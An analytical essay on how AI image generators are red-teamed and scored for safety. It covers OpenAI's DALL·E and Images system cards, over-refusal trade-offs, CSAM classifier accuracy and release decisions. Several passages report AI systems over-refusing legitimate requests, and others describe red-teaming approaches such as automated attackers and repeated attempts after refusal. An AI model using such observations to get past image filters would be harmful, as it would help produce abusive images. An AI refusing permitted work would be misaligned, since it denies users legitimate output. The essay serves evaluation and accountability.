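Human testing is slow and expensive, so OpenAI reuses red teamers' prompts to build automated tests. For DALL·E 3, Ahmad and colleagues report that the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those red teamers had written in selected areas. A separate GPT-4 classifier then checked how the chat model handled each request. To pass, the chat model had to refuse the request or rewrite it to comply with the policy before DALL·E 3 received it. This method tests the text that reaches the image model but not the images it generates.

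For GPT-4o, OpenAI collected thousands of conversations from its human testers, reran them through the safety system and scored the results. The company can repeat such a test whenever it changes a filter to check whether an old attack works again. The test's weakness is that stored conversations don't adapt to a refusal, as a human attacker would by trying something else.

OpenAI's synthetic conversations for GPT-4o produced scores similar to those from the human ones, which OpenAI said gave it more confidence that the policies worked consistently. This conclusion is fair for the kinds of attack that both sets contained, but much weaker for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which OpenAI published four months before the GPT-4o addendum, reported that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't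 work. It proposed training an attacking model with two rewards, one for succeeding and one for differing from its past attempts. The addendum doesn't mention whether OpenAI used this method.

### What red teaming can establish

Red teaming is best at showing that a system can produce a forbidden image, because one example is enough to prove it. The examples in the DALL·E 3 system card are therefore strong evidence that the early system could draw public figures from prompts that only hinted at them, even for readers who don't trust the company's statistics.

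A red team can't measure how often ordinary users will see harmful images. Testers go where they expect the system to be weak and keep trying, so they should produce them more often than the average user. They may still do worse than a large group of people who share tricks online. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that red teaming was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of the possible risks or of whether it had dealt with them thoroughly.

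Red teaming also can't show that no failures remain. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to produce a forbidden image and none succeeds. If these were a random sample of the attempts that future attackers will make, and p were the true success rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 0.1%, so we could be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. But at a rate of 0.1%, a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 forbidden images. The calculation also overstates how confident we can be, because testers use the methods they know, not a random sample of future attacks.

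Some uses only appear once the public has the product. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for the limited release of DALL·E 2, telling Vox, "There's a lot you can't predict". The 23 researchers could test what the system was able to draw, but not what a large and varied public would ask for or do with the pictures. Vox was not fully convinced, since OpenAI already knew about many of the problems, including bias.

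Red-teaming results also go out of date. In 2023, red teamers found minimal risk that DALL·E 3 would help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, partly because its scientific pictures were wrong. Less than three years later, the bioweapons expert found a few images from ChatGPT Images 2.0 more worrying. Both judgements may have been correct. Testers increasingly need specialist knowledge, because judging whether a diagram for making a toxin would work takes more expertise than recognising a nude.

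Developers have a good reason to keep some of this secret. People can copy a published attack until the company fixes the weakness, and the attack may work on other companies' models too. Ahmad and colleagues include this among the risks of red teaming. But they also list things that a developer can disclose without publishing a working attack: which versions it tested and when, the categories, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced its decisions. The DALL·E 3 card includes some of each, although it is vague about dates and versions. The Microsoft and Google cards contain very little of this information.

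Ahmad and colleagues also call for thresholds set by someone outside the company, and for ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find. Without a threshold, a developer can find any number of failures and still decide that the product is ready. For example, none of the cards specifies how many successful sexual deepfakes would have delayed the launch.

### The legal limit on testing for child abuse material

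Red teamers test for most kinds of abuse by trying to produce the forbidden image, but producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could itself be a crime. OpenAI said in September 2025 that US law prohibits creating or possessing CSAM, which makes it illegal to red team a model with it, "even simulated". This is the company's own summary of the law, in a passage calling for the law to change, but it explains why published accounts contain so little about the category where failure would be worst.

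Developers can still test parts of the system. They can check whether a filter rejects a written request while the image generator is switched off, so that a failure produces no picture. They can also use non-abusive images to test the tools that recognise children. OpenAI tested its classifier for GPT-4o on almost 4,000 images, sorted by whether they showed children or adults and whether they were photorealistic.

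Testers can also examine related abilities, which is another indirect approach. A model that has separately learned to draw children and sexual scenes may be able to combine them. In many places, testers can lawfully check whether a model makes sexual images of adults, and a model that can't is less likely to make sexual images of children. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, writes that Runway, a company known for its AI video tools, uses several filters to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults.

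These methods test the parts of a system, so they don't show how the whole system responds to a determined user. They also make the company depend heavily on its classifiers, and outsiders know little about how accurate these are. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five classifiers for previously unknown CSAM are commercially available, and most platforms that name their supplier use Thorn's or Google's. The sellers face legal obstacles to publishing rigorous analyses and have little commercial reason to try. OpenAI's published model card for its own CSAM classifier is a step towards providing this information.

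Thorn also advises developers to test throughout development whether a model can produce abusive material, to stay within the law while doing so, and to use the results to improve the model. This advice is part of the Safety by Design principles it published in 2024 with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o addendum that its red teaming for child safety followed Thorn's recommendations, but did not explain what this involved. McDowell describes Runway's approach as closely aligned with the principles. Runway tests text, images, video and audio before release "to the extent legally permissible" and keeps testing afterwards as abusers develop new techniques. Neither company discloses which tests it considered lawful or what the results were.

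Governments can remove the obstacle by protecting authorised testers. OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection to companies working to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content. In the United Kingdom, the government announced in November 2025 that it would amend its Crime and Policing Bill so that approved AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, could test whether models can produce CSAM. The plan also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. It relied on ministers to make detailed regulations, so even after the bill passed, a company could not start testing until the regulations were in force and its testers were authorised under them.

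## Safety scores from developers' own tests

Red teaming can show that a system sometimes produces forbidden images, but not how often. To measure that, OpenAI runs thousands of hostile prompts through its image generators, has a program grade the results and publishes the percentages in its system cards. Google and Microsoft publish much less, so most of the figures below are OpenAI's. The percentages are easy to misread because they can be shares of different totals. In one test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the safeguards let 27 forbidden images reach the user, which was 3.9% of the forbidden images but only 0.9% of the test prompts.

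### Safer answers and more refusals

In March 2025, OpenAI scored the GPT-4o image generator on how well it avoided making forbidden images ("not unsafe") and how well it avoided refusing acceptable requests ("not over-refused"). A perfect system would score 1 on both. OpenAI first tested the prompt and image filters alone, then let the chat model refuse requests as well.

| Source of the test prompts | Safeguards | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
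|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human red teamers | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| "Real-world scenarios" | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| "Real-world scenarios" | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

The chat model's refusals made the system safer but less useful. In 1,000 red-team conversations, they would prevent about 16 forbidden images and add about 85 wrongful refusals, or roughly five for each image prevented. In the synthetic conversations, they added more than eleven wrongful refusals for each image prevented. OpenAI doesn't specify how it calculated the two scores, so these estimates assume that it divided both by the total number of conversations. If it divided the over-refusal score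 only by the number of requests that its policy allows, there were fewer wrongful refusals.

Five refusals may be justified to prevent a sexual deepfake of a real person, but probably not to prevent a slightly too bloody battle scene. In OpenAI's results by risk area, the chat refusals changed little for erotic content on the red teamers' prompts, with the safety score rising from 0.971 to 0.979 and the over-refusal score falling from 0.912 to 0.884. They had a much larger effect on violent, abusive and hateful images, where the safety score rose from 0.914 to 0.952 and the over-refusal score fell from 0.917 to 0.795. The refusals were therefore more of an obstacle for users with a legitimate reason to draw violence, such as game designers.

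OpenAI reported a safety score of 0.999 on 25 red-team conversations about illicit activities. This cannot be a simple share of the conversations, because one failure would give 0.96 and none would give 1. OpenAI may have averaged several gradings or adjusted the score in some other way, but it gives no explanation. In any case, 25 conversations are far too few to support a score with three decimal places.

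Safety scores are hard to judge without over-refusal scores, which measure how often a system refuses harmless requests. A system that refused every request would never show a forbidden image. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report over-refusal.

### Finding children in photographs

OpenAI also published accuracy figures for the classifier that protected children's photographs from editing. The classifier sorts uploads into images with a realistic child, images with only realistic adults, and images with no realistic person. For children, OpenAI reported a recall of 0.97, meaning that the classifier caught 97% of the pictures of children, and a precision of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

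The test set had 1,113 realistic pictures of children. The classifier's recall was 0.97, so it flagged about 1,080 of them and missed about 33. Its precision was 0.80, meaning that four-fifths of the pictures it flagged did show a realistic child, so it also flagged about 270 that didn't. Many of these were probably young-looking adults, since the classifier correctly labelled only 78% of the adults.

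This balance follows from OpenAI's choice to treat doubtful cases as children. If the classifier mistakes an adult for a child, the adult can't edit the picture. If it misses a child, someone may be able to alter that child's picture unless later safeguards stop them. A developer can usually raise recall by flagging more pictures, but this lowers precision, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

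Precision also depends on the share of uploaded pictures that show children. Children appeared in more than a quarter of OpenAI's test set of nearly 4,000 images. If they appeared in only one upload in 20, and the classifier made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, it would correctly flag about 49 pictures of children in every 1,000 uploads and wrongly flag about 89 others. Precision would fall from 80% to about 35%.

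### A gender average that hides the pattern

Averages can also mislead in tests of bias. When the prompt left gender open, 79% of the individuals that GPT-4o drew were male, but this does not necessarily mean that a request for "a doctor" would produce a woman about one time in five.

OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender. Only 46% did, up from 35% with DALL·E 3. For the other 54%, all 20 pictures showed the same gender, so a user who repeated one of those prompts would probably never see another gender.

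OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set is divided. With two genders in shares p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. A split of 79% to 21% gives 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27. OpenAI may have calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, which would give a lower figure because so many prompts scored 0.

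OpenAI found that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. Among pictures of individuals, the share that OpenAI classed as white fell from 90% to 67%, and the share classed as Black rose from 0% to 19%. But the share classed as East Asian fell from 7% to 2%, so one group can become rarer even when an overall diversity score improves.

### Images 2.0, step by step

OpenAI's April 2026 test of Images 2.0 is the easiest to follow because OpenAI published counts as well as percentages. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and let the model generate an image for each. An automated grader judged every image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then checked which of the forbidden images the safeguards would have caught.

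| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Stopped by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Stopped only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Total stopped | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of forbidden images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

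In standard mode, the model drew 685 forbidden pictures and the safeguards caught 658 of them, a recall of 96.1%. The 27 they missed are 3.9% of the 685, which measures how well the safeguards work. Dividing the same 27 by 3,112 gives the unsafe-output rate, 0.9%, which measures how well the model and its safeguards work together against these prompts. Both percentages are correct, but a company that wanted to look good would quote the lower one, and a critic might quote the higher.

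The prompt check caught 60 of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image check missed. That is 69%, compared with 77% of all the forbidden pictures, so pictures that the image check missed were also slightly more likely to get past the prompt check. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both, instead of 27. Using both checks is much better than using the image check alone, but multiplying their separate failure rates overstates the benefit.

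In thinking mode, the safeguards missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures, more than three times the share in standard mode. But the model drew far fewer forbidden pictures in thinking mode, because OpenAI trained it to turn bad requests into safe ones. As a result, forbidden pictures would have reached the user almost equally often in both modes.

The prompt check caught 48% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode, compared with 77% in standard mode. This drop in recall doesn't necessarily mean that the filters got worse, because the model had probably already made the obviously bad requests safe, leaving the filters with requests that were worded innocently.

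OpenAI reran the prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden pictures to measure recall well. The 6,944 pictures came from the same 3,112 prompts, a little over two per prompt on average. A prompt that defeats the system once may do so again, so the extra pictures provide less new information than pictures from new prompts would. In standard mode, the usual margin of error around 0.9% runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

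That margin covers only chance, not mistakes by the grader. The grader passed 2,427 pictures. If 1% of those were actually forbidden and the safeguards missed them too, another 24 forbidden pictures would have got through, nearly doubling the total. This could happen if the grader and the safety model tend to miss the same kinds of pictures, for example because OpenAI trained them on similar examples. Human reviewers could check a random sample of the pictures the grader passed, but OpenAI reports no such check in the card.

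### Why Images 2.0 has two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. Forbidden images reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. In April, OpenAI had published a rate of about 0.9% for Images 2.0. The September comparison suggests that safety improved with Sunburst, but anyone who compared the headline results of the two cards would conclude that it got slightly worse.

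OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. A gap this large would appear by chance less than about 1% of the time if the two tests had measured the same thing on a similar number of prompts, so either the test or the system being tested probably changed. The September prompts may have been harder or the grader stricter. OpenAI may also have changed the policy or the filters around Images 2.0 between the two tests.

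The detailed results fit several of these explanations. In April, 22.0% of the pictures from Images 2.0 broke the policy, and the safeguards stopped 96.1% of those. In September, about 24.7% of the results counted as unsafe, and the safeguards stopped about 93.4%. OpenAI also defined the outcomes differently. In April, it graded every picture and then checked whether the filters would have caught it. In September, it counted a case as "blocked" when its safeguards blocked the prompt and the user saw no image, so that group could include requests that would have led to a harmless picture.

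OpenAI acknowledges that the September findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested. The scores are therefore useful for comparing products within the same test. GPT-4o had a failure rate of 2.9% on red-team prompts in 2025, and Images 2.0 had a rate of 0.9% a year later, but for the same reason these figures don't show that safety tripled. The September figures also don't apply to Images 2.6, which has its own system card and safety evaluations.

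### What a difference of 17 images can prove

Sunburst's rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is suited to comparing two models on the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which both models succeeded or both failed. If the models are equally safe, each should fail on about half of the remaining prompts. A very uneven split suggests a real difference.

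OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, but the percentages fit 3,112, the same number as in April. If so, 34 prompts led to a forbidden image with Sunburst and 51 with Images 2.0. The difference of 17 wasn't statistically significant, but it would have been if the two models had mostly failed on the same prompts. So at most about nine prompts can have led to a forbidden image with both. Most failures therefore seem to depend on the model or on chance in a particular run, and a user who doesn't get a forbidden image the first time may get one by trying again.

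The significant differences are all in other columns. Both versions of Images 2.5 drew safe pictures more often than Images 2.0 did, and the safeguards had fewer unsafe pictures to block. OpenAI didn't adjust for making many comparisons. It made 60, comparing two models with Images 2.0 on three outcomes, overall and in nine categories. Even if nothing had changed, up to about three would be expected to look significant by chance. OpenAI marked 12 as significant, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but any single one deserves some caution.

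### Recovering the sample sizes

The results for individual categories rest on far fewer prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category either, but a reader can often work it out, because each percentage must come from a whole number of prompts. For extremism, Images 2.0 drew safe pictures for 76.9% of prompts, the safeguards blocked 20.5%, and 2.56% got through. The smallest total that fits is 39 prompts, split into 30, 8 and 1, which gives these percentages after rounding. The figures for the newer models also fit a total of 39.

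The table below applies this method to every category. Each sample size is the smallest that fits, so the real one may be larger. But the estimates are probably close, because the failures add up to 34 for Sunburst and 51 for Images 2.0, the same totals as in the calculation for 3,112 prompts.

| Category | Estimated prompts | Sunburst: forbidden images shown | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
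| Sexual | 193 | 1 (0.52%) | 2 (1.04%) | 4 (2.07%) |
| Hate | 555 | 2 (0.36%) | 2 (0.36%) | 2 (0.36%) |
| Violence/gore | 467 | 3 (0.64%) | 9 (1.93%) | 9 (1.93%) |
| Extremism | 39 | 0 | 0 | 1 (2.56%) |
| Self-harm | 265 | 3 (1.13%) | 3 (1.13%) | 4 (1.51%) |
| Political | 282 | 1 (0.35%) | 2 (0.71%) | 3 (1.06%) |
| Abuse | 118 | 2 (1.69%) | 3 (2.54%) | 3 (2.54%) |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 245 | 7 (2.86%) | 8 (3.27%) | 6 (2.45%) |
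| Other | 913 | 15 (1.64%) | 14 (1.53%) | 19 (2.08%) |

The 0% score for extremism means that none of about 39 prompts succeeded. Repeating the calculation for 3,000 failed red-team attempts with 39 prompts gives an upper limit of about 7.4% for the true rate on similar prompts. With 78 prompts, the next number that fits, the limit would still be almost 4%. OpenAI warns that the sample sizes vary and affect precision, but the warning would be more useful if it included the sizes.

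Small samples can also show problems that don't exist. Sunburst did worse than Images 2.0 on wrongdoing, with a rate of 2.86% compared with 2.45%, but the difference is probably only one image, seven compared with six.

In the sexual category, only 10.4% of the prompts given to Sunburst led to a safe picture. The safeguards blocked 89.1%, and a single forbidden image got through. This is a good result for the finished product, though with so few prompts the true rate of forbidden images could be nearly 3%. The model itself did poorly, because so many prompts depended on blocking, compared with between 9% and 26% in the other eight categories.

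For sexual images, the failure rate of OpenAI's model alone is more than 100 times that of the finished product, which includes filters. If those filters stopped working, the failure rate would rise much more for sexual images than for any other category.

### From a test score to harm in real use

Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden image, whereas most people want something like a birthday card or a logo. None of these rates therefore measures how often ChatGPT users see forbidden images. Multiplying the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools by 1.09% gives about 44 million, but this is not a meaningful estimate of how many are forbidden.

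A better estimate multiplies the number of requests by the share that are hostile and by the share of hostile requests that succeed. The test estimates only the last of these. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, 4 billion requests a week and a success rate of 1.09% would lead to about 44,000 forbidden images a week. If one in 100,000 were hostile, the result would be about 440. OpenAI's cards don't include the share of requests that are hostile, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer.

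Even m may be wrong for real use, because abusers try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and someone who made 100 about two-thirds of the time. Most abusers probably also write worse prompts than OpenAI's testers, which would lower the rate. The count also treats all failures alike, although one convincing nude of a classmate may do more harm than a thousand pictures with slightly too much blood.

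OpenAI's 2025 test included "real-world scenarios", which the company described as representative of what the system encountered in production. GPT-4o had its worst safety scores on these prompts. With all the safeguards on, 6.8% of the results were unsafe, compared with 2.9% on the red teamers' prompts. OpenAI took the examples from different safety categories, so they probably represent the sensitive requests that users send rather than all image requests. It doesn't give the number of examples or explain why ordinary users' requests should be harder to handle than deliberate attacks. The examples were also text only, which leaves out edits of uploaded photographs.

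### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Developers rarely publish the accuracy of their filters, which are classifiers. For the filter that blocks dangerous biological images, OpenAI reported only that recall and precision on 772 test images were comparable to those of its text filters. Outsiders know even less about the classifiers used to detect uncatalogued CSAM.

The earlier Tech Policy Press article on the small market for these tools argued that their makers should publish model cards, and proposed reporting accuracy on photographs separately from accuracy on AI-generated images.

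On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier with a model card. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of CSAM, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. Vetted organisations can use it for free. It also separately flags images that may be AI-generated.

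*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) drew attention to the card's most troubling result. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it was about two and a half to four times as likely to miss images of Black children.

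An overall score could easily have hidden this gap. Suppose one image in ten were tagged as Black, and the classifier caught 88% of the rest. Its overall recall would still be 85%. The 2018 proposal for model cards called for separate results by group for this reason. Its lead author, Margaret Mitchell, is one of Rodriguez's co-authors.

OpenAI's competitors publish no such cards, so nobody outside those companies can compare their tools with OpenAI's, and earlier research found similar disparities in other image filters. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore don't conclude that OpenAI's tool is worse than others. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap but expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also write that fear of criticism and legal liability discourages companies from being candid. The response to OpenAI's card matters because companies that publish nothing will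 continue to do so if only those that publish bad results suffer for it.

The gap may not be exactly the same in practice, because the test images may differ from what people upload. The reliability of each group's score also depends on the group's size in the test. US racial categories are a poor measure of appearance, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. But a difference of at least 23 percentage points is large enough to treat as a problem until someone shows otherwise.

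OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%.

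That helps the people who review the flagged images and the users whom the old tool wrongly flagged. But the comparison gives only the ratio between the two tools, so precision could just as well have risen from 40% to 77%. The comparison also can't establish recall in real use, because both tools may miss many of the same images, and nobody has counted those.

High precision is hard to achieve because abuse is rare. If 100 of 10 million uploads are abusive, a classifier that catches 85 of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless images would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but then it will miss more abuse. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published accuracy figures help companies choose that threshold and decide when a person should review an image.

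Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results, each using a different measure. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI image and video models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a kind of precision, for the images the classifier was most certain about. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one type of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure also depends on the company's rules for bans, so the other flags weren't necessarily wrong.

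### A free filter with no published score for images

Many app developers who use OpenAI's models also rely on its free moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories of harmful content, but the model checks images for only six of them, which cover self-harm, violence and sexual content. It checks only text for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors.

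OpenAI published accuracy scores for all 13 categories, but only for text. Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how much precision a classifier keeps as the developer lowers the threshold to catch more harmful text. A perfect classifier scores 1. The moderation model scored 0.950 on sexual text and 0.637 on threatening harassment. Developers who use the model to screen pictures have no published figure for how many sexual or violent images it misses. The tests date from September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

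### Error margins for quality, no rate for safety

Google DeepMind's cards for its image models take the opposite approach to OpenAI's. They report quality scores with margins of error, so a reader can judge whether one model really draws better than another, but not how often the models produce forbidden images. Microsoft's cards for its image models also omit this rate.

Google and Microsoft give no failure rate, so readers can't check their arithmetic as they can OpenAI's. This isn't evidence that their products are less safe than OpenAI's, since Google, for example, may have run equally thorough tests and not published the results. Both companies know how to calculate a margin of error, and they could publish an overall failure rate with its sample size without revealing any working attack.

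## How the decision to release is explained

Somebody has to decide whether an image generator is safe enough to release, because a test score alone can't settle it. To judge that decision, an outsider needs to know what result the company required, what result it got, who decided, and what risk they accepted. Developers publish some of this, but in the documents discussed below they all write "we" and don't name the person or committee that approved the release.

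| Release | Published threshold | Main evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, wider preview (May 2022) | None | Few flagged images among the first users |
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | None | Fewer pictures of public figures after new blocks |
| GPT-4o images (March 2025) | None | Scores for safety and over-refusal |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | "High" capability in biology, which determines safeguards | One expert's review of images; failure rates |
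| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity | Adapted text tests, without scores; failure rates |
| Three Gemini image models (November 2025 to June 2026) | Critical Capability Levels for severe risks | Results from related text models |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (November 2025) | None | Outside tests and a comparison with other open models |

### Staged access to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

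OpenAI at first dealt with uncertainty by admitting a few people at a time. In May 2022, about a month after the preview of DALL·E 2 began, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. The main evidence was the behavior of the first users, who had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, or fewer than 1.5 per 10,000 downloaded or shared images, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

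These users were not representative of the people waiting to join, because OpenAI had picked them for being trustworthy and had asked them not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. The figure also leaves out violations that nobody flagged. Jang wrote that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence, but didn't say what violation rate would lead it to speed up or stop admissions.

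Staged access still had an advantage, because OpenAI could change the product while few people were using it. During the preview, OpenAI began rejecting attempts to depict public figures and uploads that contained realistic faces. It also improved its filters and monitoring, and said that these changes helped give it the confidence to invite more users. According to OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, a wider beta began in July 2022. But OpenAI gave no figures for how well the new protections worked. The only figure in its announcement was that users were 12 times more likely to say that images included people of diverse backgrounds after a change meant to make pictures of people more diverse.

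OpenAI also argued that wider access would teach it more about real use. This is true, but the argument supports expansion almost regardless of the early results, since good results build confidence and bad ones are instructive. Without a stopping point, a company can't use it to decide when to wait. Expanding access slowly also does little to keep a preview from encouraging competitors, a danger OpenAI acknowledged in the passage quoted in the AI Incident Database.

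The early trial of DALL·E 3 had a clearer effect on the product. OpenAI gave an early version to small groups of users on ChatGPT and the chat platform Discord, then examined more than 100,000 requests. It found pictures of public figures and strengthened its blocks on them as a result. OpenAI then tested the finished system on 500 requests from the trial that it knew were likely to produce public figures. The chat model refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one.

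The 0.7% result is better evidence than the perfect score on synthetic prompts, because the requests reflected real use and asked for public figures less openly. OpenAI doesn't say whether it set a target beforehand, so readers can't tell whether 0.7% met its own standard.

OpenAI came closer to describing an accepted risk when it discussed innocent prompts that tended to produce suggestive pictures. The launch version still produced such pictures for 0.7% of the prompts in a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI planned to keep adjusting its safeguards but wanted to avoid making the images worse, so it accepted some unwanted sexualised pictures. It didn't report how much a stricter setting would have reduced image quality.

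OpenAI also cited the record of its previous model, DALL·E 2. It had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse for misinformation over the past year, but warned that greater photorealism might change that. The record was also weak evidence because OpenAI was still developing ways to tell whether a picture came from its own models, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed.

### The GPT-4o launch and photographs of children

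OpenAI reported no new tests of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, when it launched the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. One argument that none were needed is that OpenAI had already assessed GPT-4o as a language model, and image generation added no knowledge. But a picture can make the same knowledge easier to use, which became a concern with later models.

The clearest sign of caution at that launch was the ban on editing photorealistic pictures of children. Such a limit is fairly good evidence that a company takes a risk seriously, because it makes the product less useful, in this case to parents who wanted to brighten a family photo. The ban is also easier to check than a percentage, since a parent can upload a picture and see whether the tool will edit it.

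It isn't clear whether the ban still holds, because OpenAI doesn't mention it in the cards for Images 2.0 or Images 2.5. The newer card describes a check that examines uploaded pictures and prompts together for malicious edits. That check would add little for photographs of children if the system still refused every edit, but it also protects adults, so it doesn't prove that the ban was lifted. If OpenAI has lifted the ban, its evidence for doing so would be among the most useful things it could publish, because it would show how the company decided that its other safeguards were good enough to replace a complete block.

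### Biological risk in Images 2.0 and 2.5

OpenAI has a more formal process for severe risks. Its Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can still release such a model, but requires stronger safeguards.

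In 2023, red teamers reached a reassuring conclusion about DALL·E 3's weapons risk partly because the system made scientific mistakes, such as drawing a chemical bomblet and a nerve agent molecule incorrectly. They also considered the system's refusals and the materials and equipment that a weapon-maker would still need. The mistakes would provide less reassurance as the models improved.

By April 2026, a bioweapons expert thought that a few pictures from Images 2.0 might help a novice. OpenAI chose safeguards "as if this model were high capability in biology", without declaring that it had reached the High level. The company wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had its safety reasoning model apply it to all user inputs and every picture Images 2.0 generated.

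This was a reasonable response to an uncertain warning, and it is one of the few cases in which a published finding led directly to a named safeguard. But the finding is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't say how many images the expert reviewed, how many caused concern, or what the expert compared them with. That comparison matters because a diagram that merely repeats a textbook gives a novice little extra help, while one that turns scattered instructions into a clear sequence could give more. Only one expert reviewed the images, so readers also can't tell whether other specialists would have agreed.

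In the same card, OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful cybersecurity or self-improvement risk, arguing that an image model can't write and run code in a way that would scale up cyberattacks or improve AI systems. By September, it was testing for cybersecurity risk instead of relying on this argument, but it still used the argument for self-improvement. The testing was an improvement because an image can contain code that a person or another program can copy out.

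The September tests of Images 2.5 used questions adapted from text tests. OpenAI had the model draw its reasoning as well as its final answer, but the graders applied the original marking criteria only to the final answer. Neither version of Images 2.5 crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI published no scores, so readers can't tell whether either version came close.

The April review assessed how useful a picture would be to someone making a dangerous substance, while the September tests covered only written answers. A model might do badly on the written questions and still draw an accurate diagram of laboratory equipment if the user supplied the details. It might also lose marks on questions it could otherwise answer because it garbled the text or ran out of room for its reasoning.

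The thinking mode of Images 2.0 can search the web, so some of the knowledge in a picture may come from outside the image model. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the September tests included web search. If they didn't, the result applies more to the image model than to what a ChatGPT user could obtain.

OpenAI kept the biological safeguards despite the result, describing this as a precaution. The September tests didn't contradict the expert's finding, and OpenAI reported no second expert review that might have. Removing the safeguards would have meant treating a test of written answers as proof that the drawings were harmless. The drawback of keeping them is that the system may block some harmless biology pictures, which matters to teachers and medical illustrators.

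### Google's launch thresholds and borrowed results

Google comes closest to describing a standard that models must meet before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed for child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* repeats this wording. The statement doesn't include the thresholds or the models' results.

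Keeping the threshold secret is understandable, because if it allowed any failures, critics could describe it as the amount of child abuse material Google is willing to tolerate. Google could still explain what its testers measured, such as the share of abusive requests the model refuses, and how many requests they tried.

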